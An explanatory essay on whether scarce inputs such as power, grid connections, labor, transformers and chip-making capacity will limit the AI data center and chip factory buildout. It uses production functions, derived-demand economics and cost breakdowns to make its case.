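Economists who use a production function assume that a scarce input becomes expensive, and that the high price encourages people to find more of it or use less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, describe limits that may not respond to price in this way. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and adoption each happen on their own timescale. Even if AI improves quickly, they expect its transformative effects to take decades.

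Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, divides adoption further. Individual users have to learn what a product can do, which tends to happen slowly but predictably. Organizations and laws may also have to change, which often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs of not modernizing are enormous and obvious. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan draws a parallel with the electrification of factories, whose owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after reorganizing their plants around them.

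Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI could escape these limits by improving itself. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them. This argument is strong for permits and grid connections. A utility that studies connection requests one at a time won't necessarily work faster just because an applicant has better software or even offers to pay more.

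The argument that slow adoption sets the pace is weaker when applied to the buildout as a whole. A few large companies make most of the decisions and have a lot of money at stake, and a chip maker can reorganize its own factory without waiting for the rest of society. Slow adoption could still slow the buildout by limiting the revenue that pays for new chips, but the leading developers' revenue is growing so fast that customers don't seem to be the constraint yet.

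### When a bottleneck gives way

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. They found none of the objections decisive. If AI becomes able to do most or all of the economy's tasks this century, they think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

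One of their replies is that a slow input doesn't have to stay fixed. When machines take over most tasks, the workers and equipment that did those tasks can move to the remaining ones. If 10% of tasks remain, each could get ten times as much input as before. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, that raises the ceiling on output from 10-fold to 100-fold.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, people have to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is only one-third. With the extra workers and equipment, output can still rise eightfold. Without them, it could only double. Former programmers can retrain as electricians within a few years, but retraining doesn't add grid connections. Erdil and Besiroglu also caution that their ceilings assume unlimited AI labor. If AI supplied only nine times today's input on each task, output could rise at most about tenfold,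 even with everything automated.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade, based on 65 industries. They find that slow industries reduce this gain only slightly if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if customers readily switch from one industry's products to another's.

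Erdil and Besiroglu point to how much land and energy is still unused. Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people consume, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before hitting these limits, even with no gains in efficiency. Over 20 years, that would be an average of 26% a year. But these figures don't show how soon a builder could use the land or energy. A data center can't run on a new site until someone has approved the project and run a power line to it.

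China's growth is one guide to how fast factories and equipment can multiply. Its economy sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require about 30%, twice that peak, which some consider feasible with AI's help. Parts of the AI buildout already grow much faster, but they are still small compared with the world economy and can draw workers and materials away from other industries, which an expansion of the whole economy couldn't do.

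Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation, too, is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. From the 1780s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. However, a gigawatt data center is much harder to hide than a smuggled blueprint, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves note that AI's large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate.

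Their most important reply is that slow tasks need not stay slow. A task limits growth only while machines can't do it and nobody has found a way to avoid it. As the remaining tasks become more expensive, the reward for automating or eliminating them grows. More capable AI would also be better at finding ways around them. In the production function, *a* and σ describe the methods people use today, and engineers can change those methods.

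In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a steady pace of automation has little effect on growth at first and a very large effect near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow. Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that general-purpose robots will be very hard to develop, which could spread the gains over a long time. But they think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation.

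GDP could also grow slowly while the AI loop grows fast if people insist on human teachers and therapists, because those services may limit GDP but not chip production or energy use. The loop's growth depends on the weak links in its own supply chain.

### How long the last weak links might last

Economists who stress bottlenecks accept much of this but argue that the large gains come late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, and that this takes time.

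In a preliminary paper whose numbers may change, Jones and Tonetti simulate how quickly AI might speed up economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

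If people must always do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a building during a renovation. Wiring a new data center is more repetitive and easier to plan, so it may be easier to automate.

The simulations don't test whether AI could break with the past even more sharply than computers did. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts more weight on timing. It responds to a version of the fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% instead, because it expects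 automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. For the production loop, this disagreement is mostly about physical work.

The physical limits that Aghion and colleagues describe would remain even after full automation. In their power plant example, Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity a plant can get from its fuel, but people could still increase output by building more plants. Aghion and colleagues recognize that if machines could cheaply do all the remaining tasks, investment alone could keep the economy growing, and growth could even accelerate if those tasks also became somewhat more productive. An input that hardly improves would then hold back the loop only if its quantity also grew slowly.

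## The case that scarcity raises costs without stopping growth

The supply of a slow input grows at a rate that depends partly on how much buyers will pay, and AI companies will pay a lot. Some people who study the buildout therefore think the repeated shortages they expect in the loop will mostly make computing more expensive.

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that scarce electricity raises costs without stopping AI's growth. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". The main reason, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for chips will "probably be able to pay for power".

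Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour on an Nvidia Hopper chip, such as the H100, from about $1.40 to about $1.50. He thinks buyers would hardly care, because better AI models are making an hour of computing worth far more than the extra ten cents. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) makes a similar argument about most of a data center's components and advises readers not to "underrate the elasticity of supply".

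### From one price to the total bill

If an input makes up a share *a* of total cost and its price rises to *m* times the old level, the total rises by

*a* × (*m* − 1),

as long as builders use the same amount of it and other prices don't change. This gives the 10% rise in the earlier example, where electricians' pay was 5% of cost and tripled. A tenfold rise in their pay would add 0.05 × 9, or 45%. An industry that grows 2.5-fold a year would make up even the 45% in about five months.

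Some buyers could probably afford higher computing prices. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic had annualized revenue of $20 billion and was using computing that cost $13 billion to $14 billion a year to rent. That cost could have risen about 50% before it used up all the revenue, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses.

Power may not remain a small share of the cost of computing, however. Its share is small partly because chips are so expensive. Patel puts energy at 10% to 15% of the cost and thinks it could reach 30% if chip makers' profit margins fell. At 30%, if power cost ten times as much, computing would cost 3.7 times as much.

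A price that keeps rising also limits construction far more than one that rises once. If the price of the 5% input kept tripling every year, total cost would rise by 64% in the third year and 117% in the fourth. If budgets grew about 1.7-fold a year, as spending on chips recently has, the amount built would start to shrink in the fourth year. So the middle position holds only if something relieves each shortage within a few years.

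### Marshall's plasterers

Data center builders buy electrical transformers only because their customers want computing. Economists call this derived demand. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), illustrated it with a plasterers' strike. Fewer new houses are built, so each sells for a little more, while bricks and timber cost no more than before. The most a builder can offer for plastering is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else in it.

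Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage can make an input's price soar: nothing else can easily replace the input, buyers of the finished product would rather pay much more than go without, the input is a small part of total cost, and suppliers of the other inputs lower their prices when production falls. A transformer for a nearly finished data center meets at least the first three.

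The British economist John Hicks later turned these rules into a formula. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give its simplest form, for when builders can buy as much as they like of the other inputs at a constant price:

λ = σ + *a* × (η − σ).

Here λ is the percentage by which purchases of the input fall when its price rises by 1%. As before, *a* is the input's cost share and σ is the elasticity of substitution. η is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases of the finished product when its price rises by 1%. If the input makes up 5% of cost, nothing can replace it (σ = 0), and η is 2, then λ is 0.1, so a 10% rise in the input's price reduces purchases of it by only 1%.

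A single company can therefore outbid others for a transformer without much effect on its total costs, but this is less helpful to the industry as a whole. If the supply of transformers falls 1% short of what builders want, the price has to rise by about 10% before enough builders drop out, and the industry still builds 1% less. Marshall made the same point about plasterers. If builders can't do without them, a shortage reduces house building in proportion, however much builders offer to pay.

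Hicks found that a small cost share makes demand for an input less sensitive to its price only if η is greater than σ, as Peirson (1988) explains in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*. If builders can replace the input more easily than customers can replace the product, a small share makes demand more sensitive, according to the textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities*. Chirinko and Mallick add that Hicks treated the cost share as constant, although a price rise changes it unless σ is exactly 1. A single value of λ therefore can't describe a tenfold price rise.

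### Three kinds of relief

A high price can relieve a shortage by increasing supply, encouraging buyers to use something else, or diverting the input from other users.

Higher prices for gas turbines could fund much more investment in supply. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that the three largest makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines totaling roughly 100 gigawatts. Together they were investing about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If AI companies paid twice as much for the turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment at that rate.

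The makers have reason to hesitate, because a new factory takes decades to pay for itself at normal profit margins. They also expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed. Buyers could overcome this caution by paying enough to cover a factory's cost within a couple of years, but they would still have to wait for it to be built. For memory chips, Patel says AI's growing needs took about a year to affect prices. Manufacturers took another three to six months to start building fabs, and a fab takes two years to build.

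Switching to other equipment can be faster than waiting for a scarce part. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest data centers, says the manufacturers of a blade used in certain turbines are sold out until after 2030. Patel replies that there are many other ways to generate power, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centers could pay as much as $3,500.

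The expensive generators cost $2 billion more per gigawatt, while the chips for a gigawatt of computing cost about $30 billion at the prices given on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the chips lose their value evenly over three years, each month they sit idle wastes more than $800 million. The generators would therefore be worth the extra money if they brought the site into service two and a half months sooner.

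Marshall noticed that people can also respond to expensive plaster by using less of it in their houses. A data center's owner could similarly accept a slightly less reliable power supply. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, with all the cuts made at times of peak demand. But Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

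Some inputs have only poor substitutes. Ordinary memory could replace HBM, for example, but by Patel's figures the newest HBM can move about 20 times as much data per second through the same length of a chip's edge. With ordinary memory, an expensive processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

Memory makers can supply more to AI companies without building new factories by diverting memory from other buyers. Phones, computers and other consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand in March 2026. As memory prices rise, makers of cheap phones cut production, which frees up supply for AI. However, a silicon wafer yields only a quarter to a third as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as ordinary memory, so each extra gigabyte of HBM for AI takes three or four gigabytes away from other buyers.

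### How long diversion can last

Diversion can't continue indefinitely, because other users have a limited amount to give up. A loop that starts with a share *s* of a fixed supply and doubles its use every year will need all of it after log₂(1/*s*) years. Starting at 5%, it uses 10% after one year, 20% after two, 40% after three, 80% after four and the entire supply after about 4.3. The loop can look like a minor user for much of that time, because it takes half of the total supply in the final year.

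The table shows how much time growth in the supply would add.

| Loop's starting share | Supply fixed | Supply grows 10% a year | Supply grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 7.7 years | 16 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 10.4 years |
| 20% | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 5.6 years |

Modest growth in supply barely helps. Using the input more efficiently helps more, because the loop's use of the input then grows more slowly than its computing. If that use grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the loop would take 7.4 years to go from using 5% of a fixed supply to using all of it.

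Electricity could provide a real example. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that American AI data centers could plausibly exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030, approaching 5% of the country's generating capacity. Ostrovsky's more recent figure is as high as 100 gigawatts if current trends continue. If the data centers' power use doubled every year from 5% in 2030, it would match today's entire generating capacity in 2034.

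Power would run short much earlier, since hospitals and households won't give up theirs and a grid needs reserves. SemiAnalysis calculates that American grids already have almost no spare capacity after allowing for peak demand and reserves, and will have a shortfall by 2027. Patel thinks batteries and rarely used backup plants could cover the peaks and free up about 20% of the grid, or 200 gigawatts, although regulation would make this difficult. If AI were using 50 gigawatts by then and its use doubled every year, it would take up the extra 200 gigawatts in about 2.3 years.

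### Inputs that money can't buy

The main objection to the middle position is that buyers can't get more of some inputs by paying more. A developer can't legally buy a council's approval, for example. American grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes a place in the queue as "essentially free". A data center worth billions can therefore wait behind projects that may never be built. Because the price of a place can't rise, the shortage causes delay without creating a high price that would encourage someone to relieve it.

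This helps explain why analysts disagree so sharply about power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. That can be true even if Patel is right that doubling the price of electricity adds only ten cents an hour, because a site without a connection can't run no matter how much it would pay for power.

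The usual reply to scarcity is that developers can pay for a substitute. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on-site. Patel expects about half of the capacity added toward the end of the decade to use on-site, or behind-the-meter, power, even though it almost always costs more than grid power.

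Developers can also build elsewhere. Patel expects approvals to be easier to get in remote parts of Texas, Wyoming and New Mexico, where a developer could bring in workers for a few months and house them. Data centers are going up quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India.

Developers who need one set of approvals per site can also build more on each site. *Labor Demand Elasticities* gives a similar example from New York State, which requires a lifeguard at every public swimming pool. If lifeguards became expensive, cities could build fewer, larger pools. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

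All of these options replace an input that has no price with one that does, so the extra cost again depends on cost shares. They work less well when everyone uses them. By October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, about 1.7 times the highest demand the grid had ever served. Many such requests are speculative or duplicates, but the figure suggests that developers who avoid one queue can end up in another. On-site gas turbines also need air pollution permits.

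Works in Progress proposes that regulators instead auction places in a faster queue, so that developers with the most valuable projects could go first and speculators would drop out. It compares this to tradable fishing quotas, which ended a race to catch a whole season's fish in a few days. An auction would make better use of the existing grid, but someone would still have to build the new power lines.

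For some inputs, paying more adds little to the supply for years. Patel says this is true of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them with parts from highly specialized suppliers, which have few experts and would need a long time to train more. Patel imagines a trader paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later. The deal would change who got the machines, but ASML couldn't quickly make more.

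Even this limit would leave room for growth. Patel expects that manufacturers could make at most about 200 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, up from 20 to 30 gigawatts in 2026. Reaching that limit would mean output grows roughly 60% to 80% a year, not counting any improvement in how much computing each gigawatt supports.

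## What labor, land and approvals cost in data centers and chip factories

AI companies can outbid other buyers for a scarce input without raising their total costs much if that input is a small part of the bill, as labor, land and approvals mostly are. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of large AI data centers, puts the capital cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that goes to the computing equipment). Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and the facility, land and utility works such as substations account for the other $12 billion.

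### Where $38 billion goes

The table breaks down most of Epoch AI's $12 billion total using prices collected by Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts ordinary data centers in Atlanta and Phoenix at just under $10 per watt in 2025. Liquid-cooled data centers, which most new AI chips need, cost 7% to 10% more, which brings their cost to about $10.7 billion per gigawatt. Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* lists building work, equipment and contractors' margins among the costs it counts, but not land, so the remaining $1.3 billion or so would cover land and utility works.

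| Component | Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion | 68% |
| Electrical systems, with installation | $5.1 billion | 13% |
| Cooling and other mechanical systems, with installation | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Building shell and interior | $1.0 billion | 3% |
| Main contractor's site overheads and fees | $1.1 billion | 3% |
| Land and utility works | $1.3 billion | 3% |

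Bernstein, an investment research firm, counts networking separately from servers. It estimates that graphics processors make up 39% of the total cost, networking 13%, ordinary processors 3%, transformers about 5%, and generators and turbines about 6% (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025).

### Why the totals differ

Bernstein's total is $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion in the same year. Estimates like these are hard to compare partly because "gigawatt" can refer to different measures of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Other IT equipment adds about 14% to the servers' power, so that cost equals about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to the current figure of $38 billion. The apparent fall in cost is therefore probably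 just a change of unit from server power to IT power. Per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling, Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion.

Newer chips also cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Foxconn, which assembles servers, for a site with up to 3,557 racks of Nvidia's next-generation chips. At about $9.1 million each, the racks alone would cost $32 billion. Bernstein suspects that Nvidia's high figure was also based on later chips.

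For individual projects, the date and scope of the estimate can matter more than either. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) describes a Michigan campus whose announced cost rose from $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year, without an explanation from the developer. *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (ConstructConnect, 2026) reports that the average cost of a new American project more than doubled in a year, to $1 billion, although the buildings were only 9% larger. Material prices rose far less than that, so the newer projects probably also contained more equipment.

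### Site labor, land and fees

The table doesn't show what builders pay their workers, because most of its rows combine equipment with installation. Mansour's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development* estimates workers' pay for a $5.2 billion project in Columbus, Georgia. Mansour assumed construction would take a quarter of the budget, or $433 million a year for three years. About $124 million a year would go to people working on the site, which over the three years is 29% of construction spending and 7% of the whole budget.

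The 7% may be too high for a site full of the latest chips. The project could eventually draw 600 megawatts, and $5.2 billion would buy far too few chips to use that much power. Mansour also had to use ordinary commercial building as a stand-in for data center construction. On the other hand, IMPLAN's *Powering the Digital Age*, a guide from the company whose model Mansour used, says that data center construction jobs can pay as much as double the average.

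OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, provides a cross-check on labor's share of the cost. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the site's total cost at $32 billion and its construction time at about two years, and reports a workforce of around 3,000 in July 2025. If 3,000 people had worked there for the full two years at a cost of $150,000 a year each, labor would have cost $900 million, or about 3% of the total. With twice as many workers, the share would be almost 6%.

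Site labor therefore probably costs 3% to 7% of the total, or $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion per gigawatt. In the earlier examples, electricians alone accounted for 5%, which would pay for roughly the whole workforce.

Land costs even less. The Abilene site covers 875 acres. At an assumed $250,000 an acre, the land would cost about $220 million, or 0.7% of the total. Even at $1 million an acre, it would stay below 3%.

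None of these breakdowns lists permit fees separately. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study of what makes countries attractive for data centers, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) group the fees with construction labor and land prices. They conclude that all of these have a fairly small effect on a project's economics, because most of the money goes to IT equipment that costs about the same everywhere.

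Differences between countries also suggest that local conditions add little to the total cost of an AI data center. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) covers data centers for ordinary cloud computing. Building one costs $8.5 million per megawatt in the United Kingdom, the most expensive market in the sample, and $6.7 million in Spain, the cheapest. KPMG attributes the gap to local conditions such as wages, the supply of contractors and the complexity of planning rules. If the gap were the same for AI data centers, building in the United Kingdom instead of Spain would add $1.8 billion per gigawatt, or less than 5% of Epoch AI's total.

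### Chip factories

In a leading-edge fab, the process tools that print, etch and coat the wafers typically take 70% to 80% of the budget. Most of the rest goes to the building, a cleanroom with filtered air, and the systems that supply power, gases and very pure water. For a $20 billion fab, that would mean $14 billion to $16 billion for tools and $4 billion to $6 billion for everything else. If site workers received 29% of construction spending, as in Mansour's model, direct labor would make up 6% to 9% of the fab's total cost. The true share could be lower, since a cleanroom contains a lot of specialized equipment.

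Local costs can still make a big difference to the total cost of a fab. In January 2023 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and named labor and permits among the reasons. If buildings and facilities make up 20% of the cost of a fab in Taiwan, quadrupling their cost would make the whole fab 60% more expensive.

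This would raise the cost of a data center only slightly. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of computing brings in about $1.4 billion for the foundry, the company that manufactures the processors. If the foundry raised its prices by the full 60%, a one-gigawatt data center would cost $840 million more, or 2.4%.

### The labor inside the equipment

The labor in a data center includes direct labor, done on the site, and embodied labor, done elsewhere to make the equipment and materials. The embodied labor in a transformer, for example, includes work at the factory that assembled it, the mill that rolled its steel and the mine that produced its copper, and the transformer's price covers those wages.

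The difference between direct and embodied labor matters for the production loop because electricians have to come to the site, while a transformer factory can be almost anywhere. A shortage of electricians in Texas raises the cost of direct labor there but barely affects the cost of embodied labor. Making more of the building in a factory turns some direct labor into embodied labor.

Economists trace embodied labor with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Consider a small economy with three industries:

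- Each dollar of construction pays 30 cents to construction workers and 40 cents for equipment.
- Each dollar of equipment pays 25 cents to factory workers and 20 cents for metal.
- Each dollar of metal pays 20 cents to miners and smelter workers and 10 cents for equipment, since mines need machines too.

The rest goes to profits, taxes and other things that, for simplicity, contain no labor. Equipment and metal each contain some of the other, so the two have to be worked out together. If *e* and *m* are the total labor in a dollar of equipment and a dollar of metal, then

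*e* = 0.25 + 0.20 × *m* and *m* = 0.20 + 0.10 × *e*.

The solution is *e* ≈ 0.30 and *m* ≈ 0.23. A dollar of construction therefore contains 42 cents of labor (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30), of which 30 cents is direct and 12 cents is embodied. Real tables can have hundreds of industries, but the calculation is the same. The total labor content is *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where the row *l* lists each industry's direct labor cost per dollar of output, the matrix *A* lists what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output, and *I* is the identity matrix.

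Studies of data centers mostly use these tables to count jobs in a country or region rather than to estimate what labor costs. The *Data Center Economic Contribution Study* (2026) estimates that capital spending by the American data center industry supported $163 billion of labor income in 2024, not counting the industry's own employees. But that includes wages in the shops and restaurants where the suppliers' workers spend their pay, and those wages aren't part of the cost of a data center. The estimate also leaves out labor outside the United States, including in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

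The study allows a very rough estimate of direct and embodied labor combined. The same spending supported $267 billion of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs), and labor received about 61% of it. Bernstein calculates that Nvidia's gross profit alone makes up about 29% of a data center's cost. If workers received 61% of the other 71%, labor would account for 43% of the cost. This is probably too high, because chip factories use far more capital per worker than restaurants do, although the estimate leaves out the Nvidia engineers paid from its gross profit. Even half of 43% would be at least three times the share paid to workers on the site. Automating factories could therefore lower the cost of a data center much more than automating construction, but it wouldn't help a builder who can't find electricians this year.

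### What a cost share can and cannot show

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that explains why economists pay so much attention to shares. In an economy with efficient markets, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises total output by

(the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × the percentage improvement.

If an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP, a 1% improvement in its productivity raises GDP by about 0.05%, whether it sells electricity or haircuts. Similarly, a small change in one input's price changes a data center's total cost in proportion to that input's share of the cost.

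David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed why this rule fails for large changes. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price jumps and its share of spending grows, so each further loss does more damage than the one before. They calculate that this effect roughly tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks.

The table uses a constant-elasticity production function to show how large the error can get. In this example, an input starts at 5% of cost and loses some of its supply, while the supply of everything else stays the same. The second column shows how much output would fall if the input's share of cost stayed at 5%, and the other two show how much it would fall if the input were harder to replace.

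| Supply of the input lost | Fall in output if the share stays at 5% | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% | 79% |

An input's share of cost is enough to estimate how much output falls when 1% of the input is lost, but it is nearly useless for a 90% loss, where the result depends on how easily other inputs can replace it (the elasticity of substitution). At an elasticity of 0.2, losing half of the input raises its share of cost from 5% to 46%. Extra supply helps much less than a shortage hurts, since doubling the input would raise output by only 1.2%.

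The loop can run into such a shortage even if none of its inputs shrink. If the number of chips doubles and the number of transformers stays the same, there are half as many transformers per chip.

Inputs that make up a small share of a data center's cost can still be important. Bernstein estimates that chipmaking equipment companies receive 3% to 4% of that cost, but they include ASML, whose machines Patel expects to limit AI chip production by the end of the decade.

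Site labor's share, like power's, depends on chip makers' profits. A share of 5% today, for example, would rise to 7% if Nvidia gave up its gross profit.

For approvals, the cost share is a poor guide even to the effects of small changes. Hulten's theorem assumes that an input's price reflects what a little more of it is worth to buyers. Permit fees don't reflect that value, and neither does the near-zero price of a place in a grid queue. The amount a developer loses by waiting for an approval is a better measure of what it is worth.

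### Six months' wait for an approval

Take a finished one-gigawatt data center, with all its chips installed, that has to wait six months for permission to operate. In its model of annual costs, Epoch AI spreads the price of equipment over its useful life and adds a return for investors. This comes to 24% of the purchase price a year for servers and networking, and 13% for the facility. Applied to the $38 billion site, the rates give

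0.24 × $26 billion + 0.13 × $12 billion = $7.8 billion a year.

Six idle months therefore cost $3.9 billion, or about $21 million a day. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, the loss would be about $6 billion.

The lost revenue could be larger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips brings in almost $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A site ten times as large would lose nearly $12 billion in revenue if it sat idle for six months. The estimate assumes that each chip rents for $10 an hour, but big customers with long contracts usually pay less. The owner of an idle site would also save on electricity. The actual loss is probably between $4 billion and $12 billion.

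The approval itself costs very little by comparison. If the fees, environmental studies and lawyers came to $40 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of the data center, the six-month wait would cost around a hundred times as much. Even the lower estimate of the loss is a tenth of the cost of the entire data center.

A finished fab would face a similar problem. If it had $15 billion of tools that lost their value evenly over five years, a six-month wait would waste $1.5 billion of that value.

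Many delays come before the chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled this more common case and found that a six-month delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt site in the United States by $353 million. They consider the economics similar at a gigawatt, which would make the loss about $3.5 billion. Their model is less reliable for short delays because it discounts by whole years. Halving their figure for a one-year delay would instead put the six-month loss at $2.7 billion for a gigawatt site.

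On these estimates, a one-year delay costs about 25% more than paying double for electricity over the life of the site. Project time can also change which country looks cheapest. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that total costs are similar in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but its model leaves out differences in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, which includes the time a project takes, a site in the Emirates is worth 3.5% more than an American one, before counting any effects of the war in Iran. India ranks below the United States despite much lower construction and labor costs, because projects there take longer.

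An owner with several sites can reduce the loss by sending the chips to a site that is ready for them. This is easiest when the chips arrive at the end of construction, as they usually do now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chip designers could fix delivery dates in advance, which might leave chips in warehouses until a site has power.

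## How fast chip factories and their machines can be added

A new chip factory, or fab, takes longer to reach full output than a data center takes to build. SemiWiki, an industry website, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to "ramp it up". At that pace, a fab started at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

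### From bare ground to good chips

Builders first put up the factory's shell on a heavy foundation that shields the tools from vibration, then fit out the cleanroom and its supply pipes. According to Exyte, a construction company whose figures appear in Semiconductor Digest, a large chip factory can have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools. Each tool needs about 50 connections to pipes and other utilities, so workers have to make around 100,000 connections on site.

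Next, engineers qualify the fab by running test wafers through each tool and then through the whole sequence of steps, until the chips match the design or those from an existing fab. Measurements along the way catch many problems early, but engineers can't see the full effect of a change until the wafer is finished months later.

Yield, the share of chips that work, then has to rise. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, which gives

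yield = e^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. AI processors are close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so they suffer far more from defects than small phone chips do.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
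| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Cutting defects from 0.3 to 0.1 per square centimeter gives five times as many good AI chips from the same wafers, but only 22% more phone chips. The real gain for AI chips is smaller, because manufacturers sell some defective chips with the broken parts switched off.

TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometer, shows how gradually production can ramp up. It entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it brought in only 3% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 3-nanometer process, which began its ramp in late 2022, brought in 30% that quarter.

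These times apply to a process that already exists. Wei said on the same call that developing a new process, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. TSMC avoids the development stage for most of its extra AI chip capacity by copying its 3-nanometer process into new fabs. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it has dropped that practice to meet AI demand.

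### Taiwan and everywhere else

According to Exyte, a chip factory takes 38 months to go from permits and design to its first wafers in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to builders who don't work around the clock. The Taiwanese example in Semiconductor Digest is a single very large fab, so the comparison may overstate Taiwan's speed.

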